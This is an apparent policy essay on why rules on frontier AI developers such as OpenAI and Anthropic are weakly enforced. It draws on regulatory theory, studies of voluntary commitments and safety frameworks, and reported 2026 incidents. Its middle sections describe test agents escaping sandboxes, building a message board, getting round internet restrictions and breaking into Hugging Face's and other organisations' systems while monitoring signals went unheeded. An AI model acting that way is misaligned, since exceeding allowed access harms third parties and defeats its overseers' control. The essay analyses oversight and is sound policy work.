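# Why rules on frontier AI developers are weakly enforced

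## The rules, their enforcers and the competing explanations

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, summarising a medical file or finding a flaw in a program. The few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, are called frontier developers. Since 2025 the European Union and the state of California have placed legal duties on these companies, while Britain and the US federal government have relied mostly on agreements. By autumn 2026 the new duties had led to few sanctions and little visible change in how the companies train and test their models. There are several explanations, and they imply quite different remedies.

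Enforcement includes everything an authority does to secure compliance, from asking a question or issuing a warning to imposing an order, a fine or a ban. The number of fines is a poor measure of it, because a regulator that every company takes seriously may rarely need to fine one. A better sign of weak enforcement is that companies largely continue the conduct that lawmakers wanted to change.

### What a rule could govern

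To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it while computers adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output. Later rounds of training give the model tasks and reward good results. Training takes months and very large data centres. In pre-release testing, staff and sometimes outside experts check what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer systems. They should do this in a sandbox, a closed environment that stops the model from reaching anything outside it. Employees may also use a model internally to write code or run experiments well before any customer has it, possibly without anyone outside the company knowing.

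A law could in principle cover training, testing and internal use, but it has to regulate each differently. The obvious way to regulate training is by the amount of computation used. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. For testing, a law can require particular tests, outside testers or a secure sandbox. Internal use is harder to regulate because there is no sale or launch at which an authority could step in, so a law can mostly just require developers to keep records, guard the model and report accidents. Many developers also have a safety framework, a written policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a set level. A law can require them to publish this policy and follow it.

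Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, disputes that training belongs on this list. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he compares AI with nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes large plants that satellites and air sampling can detect, he argues, while training a model looks from outside like any other heavy computing job. He gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights trained on rented machines, which an observer could not tell from a weather forecast. That seems right for a model of that size, but the most capable models need far more hardware, and it is not much of a secret which companies own it. Koonin claims only that no government can control training worldwide. He thinks a government can make developers in its own territory document capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and open those files to an official body.

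Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed why testing matters as much as release. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a German news report, OpenAI began evaluating its models' hacking skills on 9 July. An agent (a model that acts by itself over many steps) found an unknown flaw in a proxy server, reached the internet and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems because a configuration error had left the sandboxes open.

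### The regimes and their sanctions

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026 it gained broad enforcement powers, including evaluating models, restricting access to the market and imposing fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). California's law, SB 53, is mainly about disclosure. Koonin describes a series of federal steps that mostly lead away from binding rules. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's 2023 executive order in January 2025, sought to override state AI laws in December 2025, and set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators in June 2026.

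| Regime | Enforcer | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through the AI Office | Restricting a model's access to the EU market; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | State Attorney General | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Britain | None for frontier models; the AI Security Institute tests them by agreement | None |
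| US federal government | None for frontier models; federal evaluators test what developers choose to share | None; the June 2026 order rules out mandatory licensing |

The two lower rows describe an absence of rules more than a failure to enforce them. An explanation that fits the US government can therefore be wrong about the European Union.

### From a rule to changed practice

A rule changes nothing by itself, and scholars have found it useful to separate the steps between a rule and its effect on conduct. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) drew on fifty interviews at the British environment ministry, whose remit ran from pesticides to fishing quotas. The 2007 working paper of the same title lists five tasks for an enforcer: detecting bad conduct, developing tools to respond to it, using the tools, assessing whether they worked, and modifying them. Frontier AI needs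 a slightly different list, which has to start with coverage, because lawyers still dispute which conduct the new rules cover, and end with what the company does.

Coverage means that the rule applies to the conduct at all. Hardwareluxx explains that the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests under real-world conditions. Experts therefore doubt that it applies to the summer's incidents. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act may apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market.

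Detection means that somebody in authority finds out. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and they have done so. Yet Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told journalists in November 2026 that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her saying that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Baldwin and Black describe a similar problem in fisheries. Inspectors could check only a small share of boats and landings, so nobody could say how many fish went unreported, and the quota system relied on reports from skippers, who at least knew what they had caught.

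The next step is judgement, in which the authority decides whether what happened was a breach. For a leaking sandbox, that means deciding how good a sandbox ought to be. Sanction is any consequence the authority attaches to the breach, including a formal warning or a fine. The final step is the company's response, which can fail even after a heavy fine if the company pays, rewrites its paperwork and trains the next model in the same way.

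Enforcement can fail this way even when no single step looks broken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule covers 70% of dangerous lapses, and that the authority hears about 70% of those, recognises 70% of the ones it hears about as breaches, and acts on 70% of the breaches it recognises. It then acts on 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, of all dangerous lapses. This calculation ignores how the steps affect one another. For example, officials who do not expect permission to fine anybody have little reason to look hard for breaches.

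The competing explanations place the main failure at different stages of enforcement. If regulators are ignorant, enforcement stops at detection or judgement. If political leaders want a light touch, the authority sees and understands the breach but does not impose a sanction. If the problem is inertia, the authority might still impose one, but only after a long delay between judgement and sanction. If the problem is legal reach, enforcement stops at coverage. If regulators are pursuing cooperative enforcement, there may be no failure at all, because they are deliberately withholding the sanction in the hope that the company responds without one.

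### Ignorance, light touch and inertia

People who blame weak enforcement on officials' ignorance usually point to earlier technology. In interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, grantmakers at one technology foundation cited Facebook, which had let advertisers target housing advertisements by race. They said companies broke old rules for as long as ten years because "the enforcement community didn't understand what was happening" and lacked the capacity to extend those rules to technology firms. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, and that an official who disputes those details with them is like a civilian disputing the military's own statistics with the military.

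Weak enforcement can begin with ignorance and continue for another reason. The grantmakers attributed the Facebook case to ignorance, but they also said that each year without enforcement makes the lack of it normal. By the end of the decade, a regulator might have understood the advertisements and still done nothing out of habit.

Koonin's case for light regulation rests on the likely consequences of stricter rules. He argues that states keep to international agreements only while doing so requires little sacrifice, and that AI's military advantages make leaving especially tempting. He also argues that AI's benefits in medicine, farming and science are so widely spread that no government could hold the technology back for long. Rules that slow only Western developers would then hand the lead to states with no public accountability, which he calls "strategic abdication dressed in the language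 of precaution". His argument favours few restraints on development, but it still allows for oversight, and he wants developers to keep the files mentioned above and a government body to be able to demand fixes.

The argument is weaker on relocation than on motive. Koonin says that a developer who disliked supervision could simply move, whereas a bank cannot, because it needs a charter and access to the central bank. But the AI Act applies to developers that sell in the EU, wherever their offices are, so moving would not free a developer from it unless the developer also gave up several hundred million customers. The evidence on motive is unusually direct because it is a head of government's own stated reason. Koonin reports that Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of the June 2026 order, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

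The evidence for Brussels is less direct. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report relaying Bloomberg, notes that formal investigations could increase tension with Washington, where Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. This is evidence of pressure, but not that the pressure has changed any decision. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, records civil society groups urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. These campaigners seem to think the danger lies with politicians, since a shortage of engineers in an agency would not be the main reason to lobby leaders.

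Fewer people argue for inertia, perhaps because it is a dull explanation. The best-known version comes from development economics. In *Policies, Politics*, a lecture adapted from *Poor Economics*, her book with Abhijit Banerjee, Duflo (2011) describes "the three-I problem: ideology, ignorance, inertia". Her example is the education committee that every Indian village must have. A survey across hundreds of villages in Uttar Pradesh found that 8% of villagers knew their committee existed, 2% knew what it should do, and a quarter of committee members did not know they were members. Officials had set up the scheme because they believed in people's power (ideology), without knowing much about how a village works (ignorance). By the time Duflo's team arrived, only a bureaucrat checking boxes was keeping it going (inertia).

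Duflo's account of policy failure fits AI regulation only in part. She argues that ideology and ignorance produce a bad scheme and inertia preserves it, so she never has to choose between the three I's. The ideology she describes is also a cartoon picture of what poor people want, which is quite different from a considered preference for light regulation. And she is explaining why bad programmes survive, whereas the question about AI rules is why an agency might leave a usable programme unused. Her scepticism about hidden sabotage does apply to AI rules. She says failures often happen because somebody designed a system badly and nobody took the trouble to fix it.

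Baldwin and Black describe some of the ways regulators can end up enforcing rules weakly without deciding to go easy on the industry. An agency may put off its first formal step until it has strong enough evidence for the last one. In some cases, for instance, British fisheries officers sent written warnings only if the same evidence would have stood up in court. Agencies that rank companies by risk can also keep focusing on the risks they already know.

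### Capture as a source of light touch

Political leaders may favour light regulation because they find arguments like Koonin's convincing, or because the industry has steered them towards it. The second explanation is called regulatory capture. In the preprint of their study, Wei and colleagues (2024) define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through some identifiable mechanism. Under this definition, having no rules can count as capture if the industry brought that about and the public is worse off for it.

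The team held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, three with Europeans and one with a British expert. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can exert influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

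Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means getting officials to see the issue in the industry's terms, for example as a race with China or as a choice between safety and innovation. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, the influence of company money and computing power on academic research in ten, and the selective release of information in nine. Officials' deference to technical or social status came up in seven, as did the media. Procedural obstruction, where a company deliberately slows an official process, came up in one. Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed the older fear that big companies would use strict rules to shut out competitors, and one of these, an economist, thought it made no sense in a business of "billion-dollar training runs".

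These numbers are useful as a record of what informed people believed, but they do not measure how much influence any company had on any decision. The sample was small and not random, and a printed list of mechanisms may well have prompted some of the answers. The timing is a bigger problem for the question of enforcement. As Wei and colleagues point out, no jurisdiction in the study was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in early 2024, so the interviewees had much more to say about how rules were written than about how they were enforced. Most of them also did not think that American AI policy was already captured, so the study does not support the claim that it was.

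Even with better sampling, it would be hard to tell whether an official's argument came from the industry. The interviewees list the race with China as an industry talking point, but it is also close to the centre of Koonin's argument. An official who repeats it may have heard it from a lobbyist or worked it out alone. The former staffer observed that companies often prefer to support people who already agree with them rather than pay anyone to change their mind. In that case, the industry has had an effect even though everyone involved is sincere.

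### Gaps in the law, and patience as a policy

The legal-reach explanation, the simplest of the five, is that little happens because the rules do not cover what the companies did. If the doubters are right about the AI Act's exemption for research and testing, the AI Office would have no case against a developer whose model escaped during a test, however much expertise and courage it had. The official quoted by Euronews disagrees, and Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the escapes instead as a failure of the developer's risk assessment. What the rules cover therefore depends partly on which readings an enforcer is willing to test, and an agency that wanted to avoid a fight could cite the narrower one.

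Gaps in the rules can also result from industry pressure. Interviewees told Wei's team that companies had tried to weaken the AI Act while it was still a draft, by widening the exemption for open-source models and raising the computation threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. When such efforts succeed, what later looks like a limit of the law is the result of an earlier decision to regulate lightly.

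Cooperative enforcement is the only explanation under which the absence of fines might be good news. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the theory in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. Others had long argued over whether companies obey only when threatened or can be persuaded. Ayres and Braithwaite asked when a regulator should use each approach. They proposed a pyramid of sanctions with persuasion at the base, where the regulator does most of its work. Above it, in ascending order, are warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the bottom with every company, moves up a level when a company fails to put things right, and comes back down when the company cooperates. Game theorists call this strategy tit for tat.

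The upper levels of the pyramid work even when they are rarely used, because a company that knows the regulator can and will escalate has a reason to settle at the bottom, where settling is easier for both sides. In *Responsive regulation*, his summary of the theory, Braithwaite stresses that regulators must signal this capacity to escalate. He adds that a third party, such as a public interest group, must also be involved, or money will capture the regulator. Admirers of the pyramid sometimes leave out this condition.

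Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries. A government first lets the industry regulate itself. If that fails, it moves to enforced self-regulation, then to direct commands with discretionary punishment, and finally to commands with automatic punishment. A law that requires developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, as California's does, is roughly a form of enforced self-regulation.

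Baldwin and Black collect the objections, and several apply more strongly to AI than to most industries. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, escalating sanctions step by step may be the wrong approach, and the regulator may have to start with severe ones. A sanction can also be too large to use. Nobody believes that a regulator will revoke a major utility's licence, so the threat doesn't deter, and companies may also doubt a threat to remove a leading AI model from the whole European market. The theory also assumes that companies respond mainly to the regulator, but competition often influences them much more.

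Regulators may also fail to escalate from persuasion to penalties. The reasons Baldwin and Black give closely match the competing explanations for weak enforcement. The agency may lack the legal tools or the money, fear the political consequences, not know how the company has responded so far, or be too attached to its usual way of working. An agency that stays at persuasion for any of these reasons can sincerely describe itself as cooperative.

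### What each explanation predicts

The AI Office's first months with enforcement powers fit several explanations. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. A request for information is a formal demand for documents or answers, and a false reply can bring a fine. In early November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Newsit reported that formal investigations might open in December or January, while the Commission said that it had so far only asked for information and was assessing the answers. "The first actions are always requests for information", Virkkunen told ECO and other outlets. Her statement could describe a regulator working up the enforcement pyramid from its base, or an office following its usual procedure.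 The same three months would also be consistent with officials worrying about Washington's reaction, or with lawyers doubting the strength of their legal position.

The explanations lead to different predictions about what a regulator will do when its circumstances change, especially when it learns of a problem, gains staff or comes under new political leadership.

| Explanation | The regulator learns of a problem | It gains expert staff | It gets new political masters |
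|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | It acts soon after it understands the problem | It finds more breaches and acts on them | Little changes unless they bring expertise |
| Light touch | It knows, and holds back | Little changes; the staff advise or do research | Enforcement changes quickly, under the same law and with the same staff |
| Inertia | It opens a file, which moves at the usual pace | More files go through the same procedure | Little changes until somebody changes the procedure |
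| Legal reach | It says that it lacks the power, or asks for a new law | It does more where the law applies and nothing in the gap | Nothing changes until lawmakers amend the law |
| Cooperative enforcement | It persuades first, and escalates against a company that resists | It has more contact with companies and spots bad faith sooner | It may start higher up the pyramid, but still rewards cooperation |

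The column on learning is the most useful for testing ignorance. If an agency has a full account of a breach, understands it, and does nothing for two years, ignorance no longer explains its inaction, even if it did at first. A change of leadership is the best test between light touch and inertia, because a preference can change quickly and a procedure generally can't. Cooperative enforcement is the hardest to rule out, because for a while it looks exactly like the alternatives. The test comes the first time a company refuses, stalls or gives a false answer. A regulator that means to use the pyramid escalates at that point. If it keeps sending friendly letters instead, it isn't using the pyramid's higher levels.

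Real events usually change several things at once. A new government tends to change the agency's head, its budget and sometimes the law within the same year. A large accident shows the regulator what went wrong, but it also frightens the politicians who had been asking for restraint. If enforcement then rises, the earlier weakness could have come from the regulator's ignorance or from political pressure for a light touch.

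Staffing causes the most confusion because a shortage of engineers is consistent with several explanations of weak enforcement, not only ignorance. Governments choose budgets, so when an agency has a handful of engineers to supervise companies with thousands, ministers may not have grasped what the work requires, or they may have grasped it and preferred a weak agency. The finance ministry may also have carried over last year's figure with a small adjustment. In their preprint, Wei and colleagues list an agency's lack of money to enforce the rules as a possible outcome of capture, though most people would see it simply as a fact about resources.

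The history behind the headcount is more informative than the number itself: whether the agency asked for more people and who refused, whether funded posts stayed empty because the industry paid more, and whether the engineers it hired worked on enforcement or wrote guidance. Even favorable answers to all of these questions would not guarantee stricter enforcement. The former congressional staffer told Wei's team that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to favor the most extreme forms of regulation. Those offices may have understood the issues better, or the industry may have paid for some of their experts, as it does for certain posts in government.

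## What developers changed after the rules came in, and what they did not

The new rules have changed a fair amount on paper, although most explanations of weak enforcement assume they have changed little. Frontier developers now report serious incidents to the European Commission and answer its formal questions, and California makes the largest ones publish their safety frameworks. It is harder to find out whether developers also train, contain and test their models differently, because outsiders mostly see documents. The clearest changes in practice came in the summer of 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and the companies themselves decided what to change.

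### The White House commitments

The fullest record of how AI companies treat promises that nobody enforces predates the new laws. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden White House, ranging from outside testing to the protection of model weights. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what each had made public by the end of 2024.

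The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. Two of them separately judged every company on every indicator. They agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only material that the companies had published themselves, so a zero meant that they had found no adequate public evidence, and a company could score zero on a promise it had kept.

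The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places.

Scores varied widely by topic. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps it sell them. Marking AI-generated images and sound scored 92%, but companies that make no models of that kind received the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws scored only 34%. Protecting model weights scored lowest, with eleven companies getting no points. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the company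 scores they report fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats.

Some of this silence may be prudent, since a company that explains in detail how it guards its model weights helps thieves. Wang and colleagues accept that, but point out that at least one company had publicly met each security indicator, so the others could probably have said more.

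The scores don't show that the commitments changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed. A company that was already testing its models with outside experts would get the same point as one that started because of its promise. The 30 indicators also leave out a good deal, including whether a company keeps a model inside its test environment. OpenAI, which had the highest score, lost control of a model about eighteen months after the scoring ended.

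### Safety frameworks under the new laws

The new laws rely more on developers' safety frameworks than on any other document. These frameworks were voluntary at first, and twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. California can now fine large developers that violate their own frameworks. In the EU, a company can show that it meets its duties by signing a code of practice, which requires it to send the AI Office a framework that satisfies certain criteria.

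Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, checked all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. This is a severe standard, since nuclear engineers have had decades to learn what goes wrong in a reactor, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

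The second yardstick is fairer. It is the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. That score was 54%, three times the median, and reaching it would require no new practices. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. Appointing a senior executive responsible for risk, or having internal auditors check the safety team's work, requires no scientific breakthrough. Yet the median score for a risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

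The wording of the frameworks matters even more for enforcement. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If California's Attorney General tried to prosecute a company for breaking a promise to consider a pause, the company could use meeting minutes to show that it had considered one. Even a bold and well-staffed Attorney General's office would have a very weak case.

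Companies can also rewrite a framework when it becomes inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic made a much bigger change two months after their study. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

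A reasonable argument for the change is that if a cautious company stops and its rivals don't, the most capable models may end up with the least cautious developers. But the change makes the promise depend on what competitors do, and it removes the restraint in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic made the change after the duties in both the EU and California had begun to apply, and neither law prevented it. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises may encourage them to promise less, because a strict framework then carries a legal risk that a vague one doesn't.

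More recent grades show little sign of general improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies on subjects including present harms and safety frameworks. For frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, while the other five got a D or worse. The overall grades of OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and the Chinese company Z.ai had fallen since the winter of 2025. Meta's had risen from D to D+, and three companies' grades had not changed. Mistral, the only one of the nine based in the European Union, was new to the comparison and had the lowest score.

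These grades are the judgements of a review panel convened by a group that campaigns on AI risk, and a grade may fall partly because the reviewers expect more as models grow more capable. The grades also cover safety in general, so a company could comply with the AI Act and still get a poor one. Nobody seems to have published comparable grades for compliance with the EU's code of practice.

The closest study is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, which compares relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies with individual safety and security measures in a draft of the code. The researchers say this does not indicate legal compliance. Still, the comparison suggests one reason the code might change little at the leading companies. If officials write a rule close to what those companies already say they do, the companies can sign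 it and continue as before, and the rule mainly affects those that lag behind.

### What OpenAI noticed before the attack on Hugging Face

A framework describes what a company intends to do, but there is usually no public record of what happens in a test environment. The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 about the attack on Hugging Face is an exception. OpenAI wrote the report itself, although outside advisers checked key findings, and was fairly frank about the weeks before the attack.

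One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards to measure its full hacking ability. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it. While trying to solve their test problems, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material or even the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

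By then, agents had been getting around their restrictions for about two months, and OpenAI's staff or monitoring systems had detected signs of this several times.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing went on |
| 27 June | A security alert led to a hacking evaluation whose agents were probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
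| 5 July | Somebody had gained administrator-level control of an internal server; the trail led to agents | OpenAI took the server offline, closed the known gaps and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to the same kind of evaluation | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected it with Hugging Face the next day |

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings and found they had been investigating the same stolen credentials.

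OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not realise in early July that the agents had built a message board or why it mattered. The alert of 27 June worked, and responders correctly traced the activity to an evaluation, but they decided that the evaluation could continue. That decision may have seemed sensible at the time because, in a test of hacking skill, an agent that attacks things looks a lot like one doing its job.

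These events complicate the claim that regulators are ignorant. If the AI Office had asked OpenAI's leaders in late June whether their test environment was secure, they might well have said yes and been honestly mistaken. More engineers in Brussels would have helped only if they could see the alerts themselves or knew to ask for them. Virkkunen's remark that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing fits this case.

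The attack also shows how much more protection OpenAI gave its products than its research. The company says the system-level guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe, but it had not applied them in the evaluation. Testers have a good reason to remove the filters that make a model refuse hacking requests, since they want to know what the model can do without them. Leaving the agent unmonitored is much harder to justify. OpenAI has since promised to monitor its research more, which suggests it sees this difference too.

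Anthropic's models breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, and a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, so at least one may have gone unnoticed for months. Two companies with some of the best scores for public promises had test environments that leaked, and each learned the extent of the problem only when it reviewed its records.

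### Who stopped the training

The largest changes in practice came within days of the discovery. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running, cut its research environment off from the internet and made stronger sandboxes compulsory there. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training of the model responsible and of any model derived from it.

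Wider pauses followed. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause, which OpenAI announced on 18 August, covered the later, reward-based rounds that prepare a model for customers. The company also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted hacking evaluations by outside testers and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

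OpenAI went further in September, when it stopped one training run and then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the decision to 20 September, when the agent in that run got round its internet restrictions and put questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both causes may have contributed. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

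None of these accounts mentions an order from a public authority, and it is not obvious who could have issued one. Even the AI Office's power to keep a model off the EU market would have little effect on a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

The dates make it even less likely that enforcement caused the first pauses. OpenAI stopped training the research model eight days before the AI Office gained its new powers, and it announced the August pause six days before the Office sent its first formal requests. Only the September pause came after a regulator had begun asking questions.

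The dates do not show whether the AI Act influenced OpenAI's decision to stop, however. The Act's duties were a year old by August, and OpenAI's lawyers knew which powers were about to take effect. A company that expects an investigation has good reason to fix a problem before investigators arrive. If OpenAI stopped for that reason, the law changed its behavior before anybody enforced it. But OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to stop. Its agents had attacked a business partner and its own infrastructure, the attacks were widely reported, and it could not be sure that the next run would be safe. Most companies would have stopped under those conditions even without an AI law.

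Two leading developers did slow or stop expensive work, which is more than most people would have expected from a fine. The remaining question is why public authorities had so little to do with it. Their absence matters because a company that stops by its own decision also decides how much to stop and when the danger has passed. In July, OpenAI had resumed its evaluations two days after finding a serious compromise, having judged for itself that it had closed the gaps.

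Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause in February, then paused part of its work in August. The August pause was much narrower than the one it had pledged, but someone judging the company by its framework alone would not have expected it. The documents that regulators collect may be a poor guide to conduct, since developers can do less or more than they promise.

### Self-regulation in other industries

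Other industries have promised to police themselves after a disaster, and researchers have followed some of them long enough to see the results. The best-known case is the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of chemical companies. The industry's main trade association launched a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

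The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to have procedures and staff for reducing pollution, but each company chose its own targets. Every year it assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check this assessment, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Much of this is also true of AI developers' safety frameworks.

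King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme's members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies, using the reports of toxic chemical releases that American law requires from factories every year. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only between 130 and 160 of those companies were members, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

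King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some are far more poisonous than others. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit in a given year. A plant's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus this estimate, put on a common scale. A company counted as improving if the average across its plants fell from one year to the next.

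Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that membership helped hide poor performance. When every company displays the same badge, the public finds it harder to tell clean companies from dirty ones, so dirty companies feel less pressure to change.

The second result is less firm than it sounds. In another version of the analysis, which mostly compares each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was not statistically significant. In that version, the difference can be estimated only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox also consider that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully at the start. They are therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not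 speed up its members' improvement.

The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept to their old pace. The programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. If King and Lenox had scored chemical companies on their published policies, as Wang and colleagues scored AI companies, members would probably have looked better than non-members. King and Lenox could see from emissions data that they were not, but no country publishes similar data on AI agents that leave their sandboxes.

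A single programme without sanctions cannot show what sanctions would have done, though the title of King and Lenox's study names the lack of them as the problem. For evidence of their effect, King and Lenox rely on a comparison with the American nuclear industry, which also set up a body to police itself. That body seems to have worked much better. It twice gave its assessments to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. But the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition, and either difference could partly explain the body's success.

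*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) provides better evidence on when companies keep their commitments. It covers American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had committed to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through and improve their compliance when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

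The second finding can be reconciled with King and Lenox because Short and Toffel distinguish between watching a company and threatening it. They argue that employees may sincerely want to comply, and that threats can undermine this motive. Regular inspection seems to support it, perhaps because these employees can tell their managers that somebody will check. This is encouraging for cooperative enforcement, as long as the regulator really inspects. Short and Toffel also conclude that self-regulation cannot replace deterrent enforcement.

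Frontier developers made their early commitments under little threat, which on this evidence is a reasonable start, but they lacked outside surveillance. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's own on-call staff decided to let the evaluation keep running, and no outsider was in a position to question them. An inspector with access to that alert might have agreed with the decision, but someone senior would at least have had to explain it.

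Short and Toffel also found that facilities that had often broken the rules were significantly less likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves. The public knows most about failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the companies with better grades. Much less is known about test environments at the developers with the worst grades, where self-regulation is least likely to work.

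## The European Union: broad powers, first used in August 2026

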